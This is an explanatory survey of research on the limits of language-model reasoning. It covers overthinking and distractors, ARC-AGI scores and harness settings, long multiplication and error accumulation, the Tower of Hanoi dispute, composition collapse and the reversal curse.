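- Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned longer. On the counting task with probability statements, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With Python code, it fell to about 80% when asked to reason at length.
- OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the distractors, but it was misled by questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question opened like the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Adding distractors improved o3's accuracy on such questions, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.
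- DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five probability statements, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. Python code had little effect on it.
- Alibaba's Qwen3-32B became more accurate at predicting grades when asked to reason longer, while Claude Opus 4 became less accurate.

The o3 result closely resembles the base-9 failures because in both cases the model applies a well-practiced solution to a question that needs a different one. The grade predictions show another way longer reasoning can replace a good first guess. Hours of study were the best predictor of grades, but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

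Comparing a model's short and long answers cannot show that length causes errors, because an attempt that goes wrong early may become long as the model keeps trying to resolve contradictions. The declines under a requested reasoning budget, such as those of Claude Opus 4 on the counting tasks, are better evidence that extra reasoning does harm. On the logic puzzles, all nine models' results were less consistent when Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning than when they left it to the model.

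These tasks were designed to expose the problem, so they do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. But too much reasoning can also hurt performance on normal math problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss each seemed to have a range of reasoning lengths that worked best.

### Reasoning training, size and exposure

Reasoning training probably accounts for much of the improvement up to o1-preview, and for more of it than model size does. For later models, exposure to published test items is a serious alternative explanation.

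The three sizes of Phi-3 allow a fairly clean comparison by model size. Their accuracy with new names and numbers was almost the same, between 80.7% and 83.7%. With an irrelevant clause added, accuracy rose from 18.0% in the smallest model to 24.5% in the middle one and 29.4% in the largest. The clause still lowered the largest model's accuracy by 53 points.

The evidence for reasoning training is stronger but less clear-cut. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 31.8 points and o1-preview's by 15.3. Adding two relevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.9 points and did not lower o1-preview's. Every model received worked solutions and an instruction to reason step by step, so written steps alone do not explain the difference. But o1-mini also had reasoning training, and its scores were close to GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not published the sizes or training data of these models,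 so differences in either may partly explain o1-preview's advantage.

Seeing examples of a changed task can also close much of the performance gap, as the 16 worked examples did for base-9 addition, but the benefit may be narrow. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added relevant clause. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added clauses. Llama3-8B did no better on GSM-NoOp when given eight worked examples whose solutions left out an irrelevant clause.

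GSM-IC and the GSM-Symbolic templates and problems are public, so a developer can train on them or generate thousands of similar problems. A high score from a newer model may therefore reflect practice with that particular kind of change. o1-preview may also have had such practice, since it came out a year after *Embers of Autoregression* described its rare task variants. The gap returned on harder lists and ciphers, but those items were both new and more difficult, so either difference could explain the result. A better test would use new rule changes that are no harder than the published ones. If a model handled both equally well, exposure to the published items could not explain its success.

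## ARC-AGI puzzles

Changing a rule stops being a good test once developers can prepare their models for the change. The ARC-AGI tests try to avoid this by giving every puzzle its own rule and keeping the official test puzzles private. Language models scored near zero at first on each of the three versions, released in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and later reached high scores.

### Inferring a rule from a few examples

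The first two versions of ARC-AGI use colored grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. The solver usually sees two to five pairs of grids, each with an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then must draw the output for a new input.

In the first example pair of a small puzzle, the input might show a red bar three cells long above a blue bar two cells long. The output keeps only the red bar, so the rule could be to keep the red bar, the upper bar or the longer bar. In the second pair, a red bar of two cells lies above a green bar of four, and the output keeps only the green bar. Only "keep the longer bar" fits both pairs. If the test grid contains a yellow bar of two cells, a blue bar of five and a red bar of three, the answer is the blue bar alone.

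The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because he thought skill at a fixed task was a poor measure of intelligence. With unlimited training data, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, which hides how well it generalizes. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. The puzzles therefore require only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Every puzzle is unique, so a model can't prepare by memorizing answers.

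Unlike base-9 addition, an ARC puzzle has no matched familiar version, so models are usually compared with people. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private puzzles from the first version of ARC scored 97% and 98%.

### Size and reasoning training on ARC-AGI-1

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000. Over roughly the same period, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations had already scored about 20% in 2020.

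Models with reasoning training did much better. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 23.3% at its low reasoning setting. A preview of o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, a different model, scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

The table also shows the cost per puzzle, using figures from ARC Prize, its *Which AI reasoning model is best*, and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The o3-preview costs are lower than the $200 and $20,000 in the ARC-AGI-2 paper because ARC Prize later recalculated them at a lower price per token.

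| Model | Reasoning training | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 4.4% | $0.008 |
| Grok 3 | No | 5.5% | $0.009 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Yes | 16.5% | $0.010 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Yes | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | about 68% | about $1 |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | Yes | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | Yes | 87.5% | $4,560 |

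Comparing the two Grok 3 models comes closest to separating the effect of size from that of reasoning training. Grok 3 Mini scored three times as high as the larger Grok 3 at almost the same cost, so greater size can't explain its lead. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two models may also differ in their training data.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a later model without reasoning training, scored 0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but so did the reasoning model o3-mini, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. These scores therefore can't show which kind of model is better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is more informative. It reports that the newest models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

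More computation per answer also raises scores. Between low and medium effort, o3 gained 12 points and the smaller o4-mini gained 21, from 21% to 42%. Reasoning training therefore helps at least partly by teaching a model to use more computation well.

An answer counts only if every cell is right, which may exaggerate the jump. But a model that has inferred the wrong rule will usually get many cells wrong, so this scoring probably does not explain the whole jump.

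### Practice and search in o3's result

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training helped. OpenAI said it did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, though the model's training data probably included some of the public puzzles. The released o3 still scored 53%, about ten times GPT-4o's score. This was 23 points lower than the preview, but the released model also had less computation available, so the drop does not measure the benefit of training on the puzzles.

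Brute force could also explain o3's score. Between them, the entries in the 2020 competition solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by trying large numbers of programs. Chollet guessed that o3 similarly searches through many possible chains of thought, guided by a model that evaluates them, but he called this speculation. ARC Prize replied that brute force alone did not produce the score, and that no amount of extra computation would have let GPT-4 match it.

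The preview's results partly support that reply. Going from 6 attempts per puzzle to 1,024 added only 11.8 points, so most of the score did not require more than 6 attempts. But each attempt used about 56,000 tokens on average, so the model could still have searched extensively within a single attempt.

### Deeper combinations in ARC-AGI-2

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two reasoning steps, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests. More than 90% of the systems it covers solved simple transformations of the whole grid, but success on multi-step puzzles was below 10%. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format and made multi-step puzzles the norm. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the colored shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position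 of each depends on the one before.

In May 2025, o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so o3 had shown no clear ability on ARC-AGI-2. People also found ARC-AGI-2 harder. The claim that humans can solve 100% of its puzzles is based on at least two testers having solved each one, but only 75% of individual attempts succeeded.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 9.9% and Grok 4 about 16%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%.

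Some of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The model that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition had only 4 billion parameters and scored 24% on a private set of puzzles. Its developers generated artificial puzzles to train it and let it keep learning from the examples in each test puzzle. It scored higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4, although they were tested on a different set of puzzles that ARC Prize had matched for difficulty.

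ARC Prize itself believes that the leading models have had such practice, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds in the private test. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but not from training on similar puzzles.

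ARC Prize's evidence is a chain of thought from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt represented colors as numbers without saying which number stood for which color, but the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that its training set included ARC data. It does not show that the model trained on millions of artificial puzzles, because it could have learned the same color code from the public puzzles.

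### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The model gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and work out how to win. It then has to use what it has learned in later levels, which combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on efficiency. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches human efficiency on the first of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6.7% for the game.

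When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. A model could get about that score by finishing only the first level of four games out of 55. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and on September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

These scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, stores the history and sends its moves to the game. Bigio and Sanders argued in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness made the models forget. It deleted their private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The models could still see recent moves and their brief notes, but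 they had to work out much of the game again each turn.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize then tested Astra on the private games in both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

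| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published both of Astra's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

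The Standard harness is better for comparing developers' models because it treats them all alike. But the Provider Adapter may be a better test of whether a model can learn a game, because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as a human player does. If so, the near-zero scores at launch were partly due to models losing their reasoning after each move.

In March, ARC Prize had refused to use specialized harnesses for official scores. One harness, hand-crafted by people who had seen some of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness contains its designers' ideas about how to play. This objection applies much less to OpenAI's settings, because they contain no advice about the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

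The settings do not rule out that Astra trained on similar games, as ARC Prize suspects earlier models did with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to limit the benefit of practice, but training on a wide enough range of artificial games might still help.

### Whether the gap closed or the test moved

Models initially score low on new versions of ARC-AGI partly because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Failure on a new version therefore does not cancel their progress on the previous one. But such tasks would have been hard to find if success on ARC-AGI-1 had reflected a fully general ability to learn new rules. Chollet made this a criterion in 2024, proposing that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

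Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the best evidence that a compositional gap closed, because the two share a format and differ mainly in how deeply the puzzles combine rules. o3 scored 50 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The best models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so their gap must be less than 10 points. Much of that improvement may have come from training on similar puzzles, so it shows that models can now combine rules in grid puzzles, but not that they could do so in an unfamiliar format.

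The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not show that the old failure had returned, because the benchmark changed too much at once. Models had to explore, find the goal and remember what they had learned, and trouble with any of these could have lowered their scores. Astra's results suggest that memory was a large part of the difficulty, at least for that model.

Even a perfect score would not show how far the ability extends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1 to test a narrower question, whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related tasks. In the bar puzzle, for example, a model that had really inferred the rule could also identify which of two new grids follows it.

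## Long multiplication and long chains of steps

Long multiplication is hard because the solver has to apply a textbook rule many times without a mistake, rather than find the rule as in an ARC puzzle. A person who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can usually multiply four-digit ones, because the longer problem repeats the same steps. But in the first half of 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right and almost no four-digit ones.

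### Multiplication as a graph of small steps

The GPT-4 results come from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, who represent a task as a computation graph. Each node in the graph is an intermediate value, and arrows connect it to the values needed to calculate it. To multiply 47 by 36, for example:

1. 6 × 7 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
2. 6 × 4 = 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. The first partial product is 282.
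3. 3 × 7 = 21, so write 1 and carry 2.
4. 3 × 4 = 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. The second partial product is 141, which counts as 1,410 because the 3 stands for thirty.
5. 282 + 1,410 = 1,692.

Long multiplication of two k-digit numbers takes k² one-digit products, so two-digit numbers need 4, three-digit numbers 9, four-digit numbers 16 and nine-digit numbers 81. The chains of carries also get longer with more digits, and a mistake in one step causes errors in the steps that depend on it.

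Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on worked solutions and when they trained for far longer, at a cost of $50,000 for the version without worked solutions.

They concluded that models match fragments of solutions seen in training instead of learning the procedure. They counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem had appeared in the training data, and the counts were significantly higher for problems the model got right. In another test, on four-digit by two-digit products, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error, so the model had not derived those answers from the steps it wrote.

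The counts are only correlational evidence, since problems made of common fragments may also be easier for a model that does follow the procedure. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, but it does not show that transformers cannot learn multiplication. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% after standard training to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. A 2-layer model reached 99% when the researchers added a training signal for keeping track of intermediate values, according to the university's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*. The obstacle was therefore the training method, not the number of layers, though this result does not show that the model could multiply longer numbers.

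### How small errors accumulate

As with all-or-nothing scoring, a model with accuracy p per step completes n independent steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

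Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same change would look tiny, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that slow progress on short tests can therefore hide rapid progress on long tasks.

But a constant error rate can't explain how sharply GPT-4's accuracy fell. If its 59% on three-digit numbers came from nine equally reliable single-digit products, each one was correct about 94% of the time. At that rate, all sixteen products in a four-digit problem would be correct 39% of the time, but GPT-4's score was close to zero. Either its steps became less reliable as the problem grew, or it produced answers without working through the steps.

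### Carrying out a plan that is already given

A model that fails a long task may not know what to do, or it may know and make a slip along the way. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips are possible. The prompt supplies the knowledge in a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplies the plan by giving the model one word, whose number it looks up and adds to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct totals are 12 and then −18.

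They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

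Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so size largely solved the problem of length. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and increasing model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it follows from next-token prediction, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

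Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning training may have taught them to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. A simpler explanation is that they ignored their earlier mistakes, since the software removes old reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which suggests that ignoring old mistakes accounts for at least part of the benefit. Prompting a model to write out its steps or check its answers did not fix the problem.

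Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, Kimi K2 could not manage more than six, despite having over a trillion parameters. With thinking, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
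| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The last column applies the formula above, so it assumes constant, independent errors. The task is also easier than most long tasks because addition can be done in any order. A model can sum small groups of numbers separately, whereas many real tasks have steps that must be done in sequence.

### Multiplication since GPT-4

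By late 2024, reasoning training had enabled models to multiply longer numbers. In the AIhub interview *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo said that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1 struggled only beyond nine digits.

There is less evidence on o3-mini. *Are LLMs any good at mental math* informally tests seven products, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Both o3-mini and GPT-4o got the first five right, up to a product of two six-digit numbers. A handful of products with digits in counting order is weak evidence of which model is better.

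*LLM Mental Math*, a June 2026 update of the same test, reports scores of 35 out of 35 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit product. The update also corrected the expected answer to that product, which the earlier scoring program had rounded. The earlier program could have marked a right answer as wrong, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

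*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) provides better evidence because it runs the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows how often the first 15 significant digits of a product were all correct.

| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

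With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was no better than the other two. Parameter scale can't explain its gain of more than 80 points, because both columns show the same model. Size also didn't determine the ranking among reasoning models, since OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, scored 87.2%, while a Qwen3 model with 235 billion scored 64.2%.

Without written steps, the limit on multiplication has moved only slightly since 2023. Most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit products, but frontier models still cannot solve five-digit products, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

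Models still make errors on long numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the frontier models tested stayed above 50% accuracy on products of up to eight digits, while smaller models collapsed at four. All of them failed at 15 digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and found that even in addition, most models already made errors at 20. Faulty carries and misaligned digits accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These are errors in executing the procedure, the kind Sinha and colleagues set out to isolate.

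### Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over collapse

Multiplication problems are common in training data, so Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose length they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

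They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On easy puzzles the models without thinking did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models pulled ahead, and on hard ones both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models, which also included o3-mini, collapsed at very different lengths:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
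|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each color | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |

The models also began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues tried putting the solution algorithm in the prompt for two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and it did not help on either.

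Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point is that Shojaee and colleagues scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles, but the failures on solvable puzzles with three pairs remain.

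Lawsen also argued that the models reached the token limit or cut their answers short to avoid reaching it. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows complete solutions for 12 or 13 disks. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, but he attributes this to the models cutting their answers short. That would explain an incomplete list of moves, but it doesn't easily explain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

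When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they knew the algorithm, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out by hand. Sinha and colleagues draw the same distinction and point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. The failure that remains on this puzzle is therefore in carrying out the steps.

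Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had little practice with larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, familiarity affected the result more than length did, much as Dziri and colleagues would expect. The tested models date from early 2025, so their collapse points do not show where newer models fail.

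### Training on one length and testing on another

If a model learned a general procedure from short problems, practice on them should also help with longer ones. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Composition Collapse* with questions that combine 2 to 11 historical dates, such as ranking four events from earliest to latest. They counted a question only if the model gave each date consistently across several phrasings and answered each component question correctly, so a wrong answer to the full question was probably a failure to combine the facts.

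The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and could write only one to four sentences of reasoning. For the better two of the four post-trained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Yu and colleagues estimate that the failure rate passes 50% between three and five facts. For the other two, it passes 50% at fewer than three facts.

These estimates are rough because the type of question changes along with the number of facts. All the two-fact questions compare events more than 50 years apart, while those with more facts ask for rankings or for events that fall after a date or within a period. On four-fact questions, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of those about what came after a given event, but 92.9% of the rankings. Each figure comes from fewer than 15 questions. Yu and colleagues also judged that 28% of the failures they reviewed were scoring or formatting problems.

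The training experiment is more informative. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a small-scale form of reasoning training and varied the lengths it practiced. The table shows the share of questions it failed after training.

| Lengths practiced | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, with more training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
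| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with more training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on questions with two and four facts cut failures by 45 percentage points at four facts, 19 at six and only 7 at eight. Failures at eight facts fell substantially, from 71.9% to 36.0%, only when training included questions of that length. There were about 37 eligible questions with eight facts, so the smaller differences at that length could be noise, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. The model could learn to handle eight facts, so that length was not a hard limit for a network of its size.

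The kind of training also mattered. After learning to imitate written solutions to questions with two and four facts, the same model failed 76.9% of the four-fact questions, more than before the training. Rewarding correct answers on questions of those lengths lowered the failure rate to 24.5%.

### Whether the limit moves or disappears

Reasoning training would remove the limit if a model could repair its mistakes fast enough. Dziri and colleagues include recovery in their analysis of accumulated error. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong one becomes right again. The probability of being right after n steps is then

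sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which settles at c/(c + ε) in a long task. They assume that recovery happens only by luck, so c is close to zero and success eventually becomes very unlikely. But a model that checks its work could have a much higher c. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 9% per step, it would be right 90% of the time however long the task was.

When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason for up to 16,000 tokens, it failed 28.6% of questions with four facts, 18.8% with six and 23.1% with eight, so questions with more facts were no longer harder. But eight facts is a short chain, and few questions met the conditions for inclusion.

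Accuracy still falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy, but not many more, and the frontier models in *Beyond Accuracy* failed at 15-digit products. Reasoning training has therefore raised the limit on task length, in some tasks from a few steps to thousands, but has not removed it. In the addition tests of *AI-rithmetic*, accuracy dropped significantly with length for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

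## The reversal curse

A reversed question concerns a single fact, so answering it doesn't take a long chain of steps. Anyone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" But a language model trained on a fact in only one order often can't answer the reversed question. On Wikipedia facts, letting GPT-5 think before it answers nearly closes the gap between forward and reversed questions. But when a model has just learned facts from text that states them in only one order, standard training still leaves its accuracy on reversed questions near zero.

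### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They wrote thirty facts with the name first and thirty others with the description first, each in 30 phrasings. They wrote a third group in both orders, so the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer to newly phrased questions.

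| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Picking one of thirty names at random would be right about 3% of the time. Exact-match scores can miss partial progress, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability the model assigned to the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs, which covered four model sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The smallest model still scored 0% on reversed questions when it was trained on more text, with 100 phrasings of each fact.

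In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. (The paper also gives this score as 28%.) Since GPT-4 had already named the parent in every pair, the drop is from 100% to 33%.

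This experiment does not control how often each direction appears in the training text. Many articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but probably few start from her name and lead to his. A model may answer the reversed question correctly because its training data included one of those few texts, not because it reversed the fact. It may also fail partly because a rare name is a weaker cue than a celebrity's. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative because they do not know what GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same imbalance.

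### The direction that the loss leaves out

For a training sentence "A is B", next-token prediction minimizes

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is).

Only the last term connects the two entities, and reducing it raises the probability of B after A. The reversed question depends on p(A | B is), which does not appear in the loss.

Bayes' rule links the two directions: P(A | B) = P(B | A)P(A)/P(B). If P(B | A) rises while P(A) and P(B) stay the same, P(A | B) must rise too. But a transformer computes each direction separately from its weights, so an update that improves one can leave the other unchanged. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. That update does not depend on having to predict A from B later.

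Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyze the reversal curse in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. Its learned parameters amount to a table with one weight for each ordered pair of input and output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the weight from Alice to Bob, but answering a question about Bob's wife depends on the weight from Bob to Alice. They prove that after training on forward facts alone, the model gives every candidate wife the same score.

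The argument explains why the reversed direction gets no direct training, but it does not rule out reversal. A model trained on many other facts in both orders could in principle learn to store new ones symmetrically.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Models easily reverse a fact that is stated in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues placed each invented fact after three worked examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 model reversed at least 96% of the facts. Attention can match words in the question to words in the earlier sentence and retrieve the rest of the fact, whichever part came first. It can't do this when the fact is stored only in the weights, because the prompt then has no sentence to search.

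Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same data, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the invented celebrities. For each description, they checked which of four names the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the four options. Random choice would score 25%. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored near zero.

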